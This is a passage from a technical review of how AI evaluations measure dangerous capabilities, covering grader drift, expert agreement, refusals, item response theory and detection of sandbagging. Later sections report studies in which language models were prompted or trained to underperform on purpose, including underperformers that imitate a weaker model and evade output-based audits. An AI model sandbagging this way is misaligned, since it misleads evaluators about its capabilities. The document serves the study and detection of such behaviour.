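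Gemma's average score changed little because weak proposals scored lower than before and strong ones higher, the sign reversal described in the previous section. This time the gaps between versions were real, since they correlated at 0.81 between passes. The new version was relatively more favourable to longer proposals and to those reviewers had rated more rigorous. Zhang and Yang shortened 24 of the most affected proposals to about 70% of their length to check whether length itself mattered, but the gap between the versions didn't change.

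The new Gemma was also the better grader. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, while the other five graders reached 0.29 to 0.35. An evaluator might therefore want to adopt it despite the rule change, but would still need to rescore the old answers.

Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its mean score also became more lenient, and an evaluator who looked only at the mean might have raised the pass mark to compensate, which doesn't help when the grader no longer distinguishes between most proposals. The headline figure, that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed, is less certain. An appendix implies about 34% for a slightly different comparison, and with 86% of pairs tied, the selection depends heavily on how ties are broken.

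The collapse affected only the final number. The new Mistral still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, something its predecessor hadn't done. Changing the temperature made no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores. On 48 pieces of code, the same version's scores didn't collapse, although they were 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor's. Because a grader can work well on one task and fail on another, a general benchmark of graders is a poor guide to how a new version will score virology protocols.

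Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap arose because the newer versions knew more about the research. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This closed only 0.06 SD of the gap, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. Irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed the gap somewhat more, which suggests that the format mattered rather than the content. However, the real facts touched on only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had confirmed, so evidence written by experts might still help.

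The written reasons also suggest that the assessments changed. When a proposal's score moved by at least one point, the old and new versions of Gemma gave essentially the same assessment in only 19% of cases, compared with 46% for Qwen. In the other cases, the two versions mostly identified different defects. These percentages are tentative because a single language model made the comparisons and nobody checked them against human judgment.

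### Auditing a new grader before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which both versions score the anchors several times. It asks three questions in a fixed order:

1. **Has the new grader lost its resolution?** If more than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD, the evaluator should not use it.
2. **Has the order changed?** If τ between the versions is below the retest τ of both, the evaluator should rescore the old answers or keep the old grader.
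3. **Has only the origin moved?** If the versions disagree on which side of the pass mark more than 10% of anchors fall, the evaluator should recalibrate.

Zhang and Yang chose these cut-offs by convention and formalised them after seeing some of the data, so the audit's success on the three original pairs isn't independent evidence that it works. They therefore froze the cut-offs for separation and for disagreement at the pass mark, and tested them on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 graded the anchors 0.45 SD more strictly than GPT-5.4 but still separated sound from flawed proposals well. The two versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass/fail marks, and the audit recommended recalibration.

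Both versions then scored 220 proposals from the pool. The shift was larger for these, 0.73 SD, and the marks differed on 33% of them. Calibrating the scores with an increasing map, fitted to the anchors by isotonic regression, reduced the disagreement to 19%. This comparison was post hoc. The preregistered test was of whether calibration improved the choice of the top 30%, which an increasing map can't affect.

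The GPT check supports the audit less than it first appears, because it left out the second question. On the anchors, τ between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, slightly below the retest values of 0.89 and 0.92. On the pool, it was 0.66, compared with 0.82 between two runs of GPT-5.5. Applying the full set of questions would have led to a recommendation to rescore. Some of the 19% that still disagreed after calibration may be proposals that had swapped ranks. Under the same rule, the Qwen pair would also be rescored, although Zhang and Yang describe it as mainly an origin change.

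The test for lost resolution can also raise false alarms. With the reworded prompt, the old Mistral gave 60% of the anchors the same score, which is over the limit, but it still separated sound from flawed anchors by 1.17 SD. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check whenever a result is close to a cut-off. They found that about 24 anchors were enough for graders that worked normally, as long as the set was deliberately built to include both sound and flawed cases. For the GPT pair, smaller sets reproduced the recommendation only about 70% of the time, because 12.5% is so close to the 10% cut-off.

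In the preregistered audit of essay scoring discussed in the previous section, Sunkavalli compared five pairs of grader versions from Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. In every pair, one version graded more harshly than the other, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school had switched graders between two groups of equally good students, the second group could have appeared 133 points worse. Correcting the scores by a constant removed almost all of this false decline.

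Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. This test takes less work than Zhang and Yang's, but it checks only for a change in severity and could miss a rule change that leaves the mean score the same. It also has to be run while the old grader is still available, because afterward an evaluator can't compare the two versions on anything new. A provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's 12 graders after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

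Sunkavalli also found that averaging repeated scores made a grader more consistent but not as accurate as a human. Averaging reduces random noise but not consistent bias, so a grader that is 100 points too harsh will still be about 100 points too harsh after ten attempts. On the English essays, the most lenient and harshest graders differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

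### Comparing a grader with experts on dangerous content

So far the evidence has come from outside dangerous-capability testing. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. The grader gave two kinds of score, both from 0 to 100. The defence score measured how well a model resisted an automated attacker that pressed it for hazardous information over five rounds, so a higher score meant a safer model. The harm score measured how usable the hazardous content was when a model complied, so a higher score meant a more dangerous answer.

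Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers, without seeing the grader's scores or which model had produced them. The grader's rank correlation with the experts' average was 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores were higher than the experts' by 23.8 points on defence and 18.4 points on harm. The higher defence scores make models look safer than the experts thought, while the higher harm scores make their answers look more dangerous.

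Subtracting the average gap wouldn't correct the scores, because the gap varied widely with the experts' verdict:

| Experts' majority verdict | Median gap, defence | Median gap, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The two columns show opposite trends because one scale measures defence and the other measures harm. Safe conversations get high defence scores and unsafe answers get high harm scores, so in both columns the gap is smallest where the experts' scores tend to be highest. A generous grader would produce a similar pattern on a scale that ends at 100, since it has less room to add points near the top. The gap can therefore vary even if a single increasing function maps the experts' scores to the grader's, and that would count as a threshold shift.

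Sorting cases by one of the scores being compared can create such patterns artificially, as Sunkavalli's essays showed, but this isn't the main explanation, at least for defence. When Jin and colleagues sorted the conversations by the grader's verdict instead, the average gap was again largest for the unsafe ones, at 40 points, against 17 for the safe ones. Random errors by the grader would have pushed the result the other way, because the conversations it rated unsafe would include some that it had scored too low.

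The rank correlations are the stronger evidence against a pure threshold shift. The experts agreed so well with one another that a noise-free grader using the same rule should have correlated with their average at roughly 0.97 or 0.98. The 95% intervals for the actual correlations reach only 0.88 for defence and 0.79 for harm. The grader was probably either noisy or weighing the evidence differently from the experts. Repeated scores from the grader would help to tell which.

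Jin and colleagues conclude that the grader can rank models but can't measure absolute risk. The warning about absolute risk is well supported, since calibrating the grader to the experts lowered the 12 models' average harm scores from a range of 69 to 78 to a range of 52 to 56. A policy that required action at 65 points would apply to every model before calibration and to none after it.

The claim about ranking is better supported for defence than for harm. Defence scores were up to 39 points apart, and the models' order hardly changed when five other language models graded the answers (a correlation of 0.99). Harm scores were all within 9 points of one another, and the correlation was only 0.78. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers of OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other graders did on average, but those of other developers' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. That difference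 of 5 or 6 points is large relative to the 9-point range, so some of the harm ranking may reflect GPT-4o-mini's higher scores for GPT models.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy institute RAND, tested whether better instructions can make automated graders agree more closely with experts. It tried five ways of prompting the graders on essays, harmful requests and two biology benchmarks whose contents are private. One benchmark, BioTAQ, asks how to design and create bacteria that secrete a type of toxin, and three biologists with doctorates marked the answers. In the other, TwistDNA, an AI agent tries to order a DNA sequence from a supplier.

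The simplest method, which gives the grader the experts' whole rubric in one prompt, had the best results, and breaking the rubric into smaller criteria did worse. The simplest method's average absolute error, normalised for the scale, was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline graders'. But the baselines used essentially the same prompt with different, mostly smaller models, so the improvement reflects a better model more than a better prompt. In some cases the automated grader was as accurate as people without specialist training, although only three such people were in each comparison.

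Average absolute error is also a limited guide to whether a grader's scores can be corrected. A grader that is always 10 points too high has the same average error as one that is 10 points too high on half the answers and 10 points too low on the rest. Subtracting 10 points from every score corrects the first grader but leaves the second grader's average error unchanged. Dev and colleagues recommend checking a grader against domain experts before using it. For a frontier evaluation, those checks should include answers from the new model, since the BioTAQ answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and much weaker model.

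### Estimating the grader and the tested model together

The experts in Jin and colleagues' study also differed in how harshly they marked. Their average defence scores were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2, so a model marked only by the third expert would have looked much less safe. In practice the grader and the tested model often change together, for example when people mark last year's model and an automated grader marks this year's. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute for separating the effect of the grader from the effect of the model.

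The method assumes that each score comes from a hidden continuous quantity *φ*, and that a series of cut points *c*₁, *c*₂, … divides its range into the grades on the rubric. For an answer from one of two models, marked by one of two graders,

*φ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*X*_grader + *β*₂*X*_model.

*X*_grader is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and *X*_model is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. *β*₁ therefore measures half the difference in severity between the graders, and *β*₂ half the difference between the models. The chance of a score of *j* or lower follows from

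log[P(score ≤ *j*) / P(score > *j*)] = *c_j* − *φ*.

This is called an ordered logistic model. It estimates the cut points from the data, so it doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Lowering *φ* by 1 has the same effect as raising every cut point by 1, so a grader's severity in this model is a threshold shift.

Suppose an answer passes with a score of 7 or more, the cut point just below 7 is 0.5, *β*₀ is 0, *β*₁ is −0.5 and *β*₂ is 0.8. The expected pass rates are:

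| | Model B (old) | Model A (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Human grader | 31% | 69% |
| Automated grader | 14% | 45% |

If the evaluator compares the old model's human marks with the new model's automated marks, the pass rate seems to rise by 14 percentage points, from 31% to 45%. If the same human grader had marked both models, it would have risen by 38 points, so switching to the stricter automated grader hides more than half of the improvement.

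The evaluator can tell a better model from a more lenient grader only if the model and the grader don't always change together in the data. If people marked only model B and the automated grader marked only model A, the two *X* values would always be equal and the data would determine only the sum of *β*₁ and *β*₂. Having both graders mark some of the same answers solves this. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, and the evaluator can use these ranges to see whether there are enough shared answers to separate the two effects.

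Additional terms can represent changes that a single severity value can't. One term gives each combination of grader and tested model its own effect, which would show up if GPT-4o-mini favoured GPT models. Another gives each combination of grader and item its own effect, which would show up if one grader were harsh on protocols and lenient on diagnoses. Either term allows the ranking of answers to change, so a clear effect suggests a change in the grading rule. With several experts and several automated graders, a hierarchical version treats each grader's severity as a draw from a distribution for its type, expert or automated, which helps when some experts have marked only a few answers.

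Dubois and colleagues show how differences in graders' severity can explain poor agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was below zero. When they simulated the same marks with each grader's severity removed, α rose substantially. The graders had been judging the answers in similar ways but with different thresholds. All of the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate how to use the method, not how real graders behave.

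The equations also use the same spacing between cut points for every grader. If one expert never uses the top of the scale, as happened with the harm scores in Jin and colleagues' study, a single severity value won't fully describe how that expert grades. The evaluator must then let the cut points vary between graders, which requires more shared answers.

### Agreement when failures are rare

The most common check on a pass/fail grader is how often it agrees with a reference. When most items pass, agreement can be high even if the grader can't detect failures. In BIABench, agreement on 221 critical items was 97%, but only 8 of the items were failures. A grader that passed every item without reading it would have agreed with the reference on 213 of them, or 96%.

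Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own pass rate:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In BIABench it was 0.52. If the 8 failures are those in the reference marks, only one table fits the rounded figures. The grader must have failed 7 items, of which 4 were among the 8. It would then have missed half of the failures and failed 3 items that should have passed. The disagreements run in both directions, so a different threshold alone wouldn't explain them.

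Eight failures are too few to measure a grader's miss rate well. If a grader misses 4 of the 8, the exact 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from 16% to 84%. The same problem arises in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where passes may be the rare result instead. If 8 of 221 attempts at a weapons-related task succeed, a grader that marks every attempt as a failure will still be right 96% of the time.

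κ has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how common failures are. Take a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If half of the answers are failures, κ is 0.85. If 8 in 221 are failures, κ is 0.53, although the grader is exactly as accurate on each kind of answer. A κ of about 0.5 therefore doesn't show by itself whether a grader is poor or failures are rare, so the evaluator should publish the full table of counts, or at least the two error rates.

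Marking more cases sampled in the usual way would add failures slowly. Experts can add them more efficiently by marking a sample that deliberately includes more suspected failures, similar to the 30 safe, 30 borderline and 30 unsafe conversations on which Jin and colleagues compared their automated graders. Such a sample gives better estimates of both error rates, as long as the evaluator doesn't choose cases by whether the grader got them right. The sample's overall agreement and κ apply only to its mix of cases, so the evaluator has to reweight the cases before applying either number to the full evaluation.

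## When the tested model answers differently

Even if the items and the grader stay the same, a pass rate can fall because the tested model behaves differently. The model may be less capable than before. It may refuse more often, and the evaluation may count refusals as failures. It may do worse only on dangerous items, which is sandbagging if the underperformance is deliberate. Or it may ignore the content of the questions, for example by always choosing option E. All four can produce the same pass rate, but the model has become less capable only in the first case.

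### Refusals that count as failures

Refusals are the easiest of these causes to check, because most are visible in the transcripts. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows how much they can affect scores, though on medical questions that don't test dangerous capabilities. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Claude Fable 5 came last of four models when refusals counted as wrong, but first when they were excluded, with 96.6% against 94.3% to 96.0% for the others.

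The missed questions also look different from ordinary failures. Of the 258 questions Claude Fable 5 missed, the other three models all answered the same 215 (83%) correctly. Their scores imply that all three together were right on at least 85% of the whole test, so the missed questions were almost as easy for them as a random sample. A model that lacked knowledge would have missed mostly hard questions.

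Evaluators of hacking ability treat refusals differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused attempts at Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns refused attempts instead of counting the refusals as failures. The choice hardly mattered in *PentestEval*, since models refused only 6 of 648 attempts to write or revise an exploit.

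When refusals are common, the evaluator can at least report the lowest and highest scores the model could have gotten by answering every item. In the first section's example, the model passed 40 of 100 items and refused 35, so its score could have been anywhere from 40 to 75. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's test on high-concern human pathogens, so its range is more than 90 percentage points wide. Its high score on the items it answered is weak evidence of how it would have done on the ones it refused.

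A refusal may also contain a useful answer. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on nine protein-design tasks in which an AI agent uses specialised biological models. On one task, every run included a refusal statement, yet the model still earned points. It would decline, offer a supposedly safer alternative and then provide much of what the original task required. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes every run with a refusal statement, which left no runs to score on this task. Marking the runs as failures would have hidden the help the model gave. The grader should score the whole answer and record the refusal separately.

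Some refusals come from a provider's filter, which can block a request before the model sees it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the provider's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts at routine biology tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. UK AISI has providers' cyber filters switched off in its tests to measure the most a model can do. A pass rate from such a test isn't comparable with one from the public service, even if the model is the same.

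### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from human testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each item. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

*θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model passes half the time. The slope *a* measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If *θ* is one unit above *b*, the chance is 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2.

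If every slope is 1, a loss of ability lowers the model's pass rate on every item and leaves the items in the same order of difficulty. For example, when *θ* falls by 1.1, a pass rate of 90% drops to 75%, 50% drops to 25%, and 10% drops to about 4%.

The theory also lets evaluators compare models that answered different items, because *θ* accounts for how hard those items were. An evaluator could leave out refused items and estimate ability from the others. This works only if, among items of equal difficulty, refusal is unrelated to whether the model would have passed. If a model refuses the pathogen questions it knows best, the estimate will be too low.

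Estimating the difficulties and slopes requires results from many models, which dangerous-capability evaluations often lack. Even with many models, the slopes can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models into two halves and found the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half. On two benchmarks, those items kept only 28% and 38% of their slope in the other half. Adding prior distributions, which discourage extreme values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

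### Items that change for models of equal ability

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing it. In human testing, the groups might speak different languages. In an AI evaluation, they could be the same 50 models with and without a new safety prompt. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the log-odds of passing in the second group as

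(*a* + *γ*)*θ* + *d* + *δ*,

where *d* is −*ab*, and *γ* and *δ* are the changes from the first group. If only *δ* differs from zero, the log-odds change by the same amount at every ability, which is uniform DIF. If *γ* differs from zero, the change depends on ability, which is non-uniform DIF. Here is an invented item with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0:

| Ability *θ* | Without the prompt | Uniform DIF (*δ* = −1) | Non-uniform DIF (*δ* = −0.7, *γ* = −0.7) |
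|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 33% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 48% |

Uniform DIF corresponds to a shifted threshold, because each model needs one more unit of ability to have the same chance as before. Non-uniform DIF changes the response function. In the last column, the weakest models are unaffected, while the strongest lose 40 points. This could happen if only capable models recognised the question as hazardous and refused it.

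The comparison with thresholds holds for one item at a time. If a prompt makes this item one unit harder and leaves another item, with a difficulty of 0.5, unchanged, their order of difficulty reverses. That is a rule change for the evaluation as a whole, although neither item shows more than uniform DIF. A single model tested before and after a change has only one ability in each condition, so its results can show that the order reversed but not whether an item's slope changed.

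### When every item becomes harder

If every item becomes harder by the same amount *k*, the marks look exactly as they would if the model's ability had fallen by *k*, because

*a*(*θ* − (*b* + *k*)) = *a*((*θ* − *k*) − *b*).

Adding more items or more attempts can't separate the two explanations, because each item has the same chance of being passed under both. A model that has become less willing to answer any kind of virology question could therefore be indistinguishable from one that knows less virology.

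*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces this problem with translated benchmarks. The same models take each test in several languages, but the language itself affects how well they do, so there is no clear way to match them on ability. The study instead tests whether the items rank in the same order across languages, both by difficulty and by slope. Like the ranking test for graders, this method can't detect a shift shared by all items.

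The data can show that items changed in difficulty relative to one another, but not which of them changed. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items of equal slope. At the same ability, the log-odds of passing the first three are the same in both groups, while the second group's are higher by 0.6 on the fourth item and 0.8 on the fifth. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth item is unchanged, they will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8 and conclude that the first three items became harder by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2. This account fits the data as well as the true one, and in both the fifth item became easier by 0.8 relative to the first.

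An analyst can choose between the accounts by assuming that most items didn't change and picking the ability shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute item changes. For equal slopes, this shift is the median change. In the example the median is zero, and the method recovers the true account. The method fails when a change affects most of the test. If safety training made 60 of 100 virology items harder by two units, the analyst would wrongly conclude that those 60 items were unchanged, that the model had lost ability, and that the other 40 items had become easier.

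### Harmless questions as anchors

Evaluators can avoid relying on the majority by choosing anchor items, which are items they have reason to think the change doesn't affect. For a dangerous question about a laboratory technique, the anchor could be a question about the same technique with a harmless organism. It should need the same skill but give the model no reason to refuse or hold back.

Suppose a model's pass rate falls from 60% to 35% on dangerous items but only from 60% to 58% on matched anchors. If the items within each set are about equally hard, the log-odds of passing fall by 1.02 on the dangerous items and by 0.08 on the anchors. Lower ability explains the 0.08, and the remaining 0.94 must come from something specific to the dangerous items. If the anchors had also fallen to 35%, the evaluator would attribute the whole drop to lower ability, which would be a serious mistake if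 the model had refused items in both sets.

SecureBio's results suggest that this can happen in real evaluations. Its test of basic molecular biology covers techniques that any laboratory working with pathogens needs, so it is a natural source of anchors for the pathogen test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions. The pre-release GPT-5.5, tested without the provider's biology filter, refused none of them and only 0.1% of the pathogen test, so the anchors would have worked for that model.

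Wintermute and colleagues found the same problem across many systems. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks whose hazards were hidden in attached data, such as a protein sequence that encodes a toxin. They ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and the two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. If an evaluator used the routine tasks as anchors, a rise in refusals could make the hazardous tasks appear to have become easier.

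However, the two sets weren't matched as anchors should be. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the red-team tasks avoided them, and Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted to the wording. They don't claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe. But even clearly benign wording may not prevent refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of attempts at 12 biology prompts classed as benign and 100% of attempts at those classed as borderline. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of all prompts in the same condition.

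An evaluator should count refusals on the anchor questions before using them to estimate ability. A model would refuse fewer anchor questions from a distant subject such as algebra, but it can lose skill in virology without getting worse at algebra. Using several anchor sets and reporting how much the conclusion depends on which set is used is safer than relying on one.

Anchors can also fail if the model recognises the evaluation and deliberately does worse on every question, including the harmless ones. The anchor results will then again suggest a real loss of ability.

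### Looking for improbable patterns

Without a trusted anchor, an evaluator can still check whether a model's passes and failures make sense together. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unusual pattern, whatever its total score. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual it is. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, *l*_z, starts with the log-likelihood of the marks,

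*L* = Σ log(probability of the observed mark),

where the probability is P(pass) for a passed item and 1 − P(pass) for a failed one, at the model's estimated ability. Then

*l*_z = (*L* − expected *L*) / standard deviation of *L*.

If a model of a certain ability is expected to pass four items with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, passing only the first two gives an *l*_z of 0.8. Passing only the last two gives the same 50% pass rate but an *l*_z of −5.1.

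Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items in total. Five benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other three cover needless refusals, harm in health contexts and truthfulness. None tests dangerous capabilities. A "pass" is the response the benchmark rewards, which for harmful requests is usually a refusal. To imitate sandbagging, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised scores on the benchmark used for the detection test, whereas a model hiding a capability would lower its score. The statistic is designed to detect improbable patterns in either direction.

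Some instructions applied to every item (uniform sandbagging). Others applied only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest (targeted) or to items with a certain trigger (triggered). The test used 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It flagged any run with *l*_z at or below −0.87, a cut-off that flags 10% of the 171 genuine models with results on these items. The ability-shift test in the last column needs more information, because it compares the model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate:

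| Instruction | Runs flagged by person-fit | Median change in estimated ability | Runs flagged by ability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted or triggered | 90% (targeted), 97% (triggered) | +0.24 to +0.35 | not given separately |
| Uniform | 35% | +1.69 | 84% |

Person-fit misses most uniform sandbagging because a model that is more cautious everywhere resembles a naturally cautious model. The ability-shift test catches most of these runs, and the two tests together flagged 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. But a model whose ability has really changed would also fail the ability-shift test, so the test can detect a shift but can't identify its cause.

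The tests would be less useful in practice than their detection rates suggest. Each person-fit rate comes from only 30 or 31 runs. Targeting a model's weakest category may also have made detection easier, because it adds passes where the model would normally fail. Many flags would also be false alarms. If 5% of models underperformed selectively and the test caught 90% of them, then among 1,000 models it would flag 45 of the 50 that underperformed and 95 of the 950 that didn't, so about two thirds of the flags would be wrong. Using both tests can only add to the false alarms.

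An honest AI system's results can also fit a single-ability statistical model poorly because the test items measure more than one ability. Across the eight benchmarks, one ability explained 47% of the variance between AI systems, while three explained 77%. A virology test, for example, requires both knowledge and willingness to answer, and one can increase without the other. A single-ability model can therefore make a knowledgeable but cautious system look erratic even when it behaves consistently.

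Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked whether a provider was still serving the same model under the same name. One model's marks on a truthfulness benchmark changed on 33.6% of items over two months, when resampling alone was expected to change about 2%. An evaluator who attributed that change to sandbagging might have been testing a different model.

### Choosing a position instead of an answer

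Multiple-choice tests allow another check, which psychologists use on patients suspected of faking memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance, and that scoring well below chance requires knowing the right answers in order to avoid them. On 100 questions with two options each, a guesser would get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time. But when small language models were told to underperform, none scored significantly below chance. One of them chose certain answer positions instead.

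To find out whether the model was following the positions or the options in them, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten options each. Every model answered with and without an instruction to underperform, and with the options in their original and in rotated order. To measure how strongly the answers clustered at a few positions, Cacioli used their normalised entropy,

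−Σ *p_k* log *p_k* / log 10,

where *p_k* is the share of answers at position *k*. It is 1 when a model uses all ten positions equally and 0 when it always uses the same one. If half of the answers are E and the rest are spread evenly, it is 0.78.

Only Llama 3 8B followed the instruction to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% and its entropy from 0.972 to 0.681, with about half of its answers at E. Rotating the options changed the content at every position but barely changed how often the model chose each position. As a result, its accuracy on the rotated questions was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Without the instruction, rotation had no significant effect on accuracy.

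The study's main preregistered test compared the model's answers to each question before and after rotation, and the result was inconclusive. The model had to give the same letter both times on more than half of the questions to count as following positions, but it did so on only 37.3%. It still preferred E and its neighbours overall, but the content partly determined which questions got those letters. At a higher temperature, the preference remained, but answers to individual questions became even less stable.

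In a follow-up, Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, compared six kinds of instruction on two versions of Llama 8B, using the same 2,000 questions. This study added a measure of whether the models still responded to content. It is the rank correlation between a question's difficulty under honest conditions and whether the model answered it correctly when told to underperform. A negative value means that the model still did better on the easier questions, and a value near zero suggests that it ignored the content. The results for honest answering and three of the instructions were:

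| Instruction | Accuracy, Llama 3 / 3.1 | Entropy | Difficulty–accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38% / 41% | 0.97 / 0.98 | – |
| Vague | 30% / 33% | 0.92 / 0.92 | −0.57 / −0.58 |
| Direct | 22% / 22% | 0.70 / 0.60 | −0.37 / −0.36 |
| Two-step | 10% / 13% | 0.01 / 0.20 | +0.07 / −0.01 |

Under the direct instruction, both models strongly favoured one position but still did better on easier questions. Entropy alone would have suggested that their answers were worthless. Cacioli's two screens, one for concentrated positions and one for a correlation near zero, agreed on only three of the six instructions for each model. (The difficulty measure is crude, since each model answered each question only once under honest conditions. "Difficult" therefore means that the same model got the question wrong.)

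The two-step instruction came closest to making the model answer without regard to the question's content. Llama 3 chose position I 99.9% of the time, the same position it chose when given the answer format without a question. In item response theory terms, the slopes had fallen to about zero. The model's chance of being right depended on the position of the correct answer, whatever the question's difficulty.

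Cacioli suggests that the models may have been unable to carry out two steps, or may have fallen back on a preferred letter, so the behaviour isn't necessarily a clever way to hide knowledge. Compressing the models to run on a desktop computer may also have contributed. A larger model might follow the same instruction by avoiding right answers while spreading its choices evenly, and measuring entropy would not detect this. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because other unusual prompts might make an honest model favour one position.

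These checks apply only to multiple-choice items. An evaluator can rotate the options and compare accuracy by the position of the right answer. A large gap shows that the pass rate depends partly on where the right answers are placed, so a test with them in other positions could have given a very different result.

### From a changed pattern to an intention

These measures can show that a model's decision rule has changed, so that it passes and fails different items than its ability would predict, but they can't show that the change was intentional. Refusals, a provider's filter, patchy training data or a misunderstood instruction can all cause it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could even accidentally train a model to underperform, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

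A normal response pattern doesn't show that a model is performing at its full ability either, because a model can underperform and still produce one. If it imitates a weaker model, it will pass easy items and fail hard ones. Its *l*_z will be ordinary, its answers will be spread across the answer positions, and its ability estimate under item response theory will be lower. A comparison with anchor items won't detect this if the model imitates the weaker model on those too.

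Taylor and colleagues tested a version of this in a game between two teams at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other three had odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their scores. The second team had to find the underperformers. At first it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging the three models that didn't underperform. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed against underperformers trained to imitate a weaker model.

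Training the models worked better than observing them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove sandbagging. The second team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training before a test to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether there was any. Evaluators who need to know the most a model can do can use its score after training without determining whether it had underperformed on purpose.

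The recommendation has limits. The underperforming models all came from one base model, and training may have restored their performance more easily than it would for a model that underperformed of its own accord. The tasks also had clear right answers, so one demonstration was enough to show full performance. For a long, open-ended task such as planning an experiment, there may be no single correct demonstration.

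## What finer-grained scores reveal, and what they do not

Pass/fail results are least informative when a model fails almost every attempt, which is also when an evaluator most needs to know whether the model is getting closer to a dangerous capability. A graded score can show progress among the failed attempts. How much information it adds depends mainly on how rare passes are.

Suppose the attempts have underlying scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an attempt passes if its score is above a cut. With the scores from *n* attempts, the evaluator can estimate the mean with a sampling variance of 1/*n*. With only the marks, they have to work back to the mean from the pass share *p*. Let *z* be the distance from the mean to the cut, and *φ*(*z*) the height of the normal curve there. A small rise of *δ* in the mean raises *p* by about *φ*(*z*)*δ*, while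 the pass rate has a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variance of the inferred mean is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)/[*nφ*(*z*)²], and the marks keep this fraction of the information:

*φ*(*z*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

| Pass share | Information kept | Pass/fail attempts that match 100 graded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | about 160 |
| 10% | 34% | about 290 |
| 5% | 22% | about 450 |
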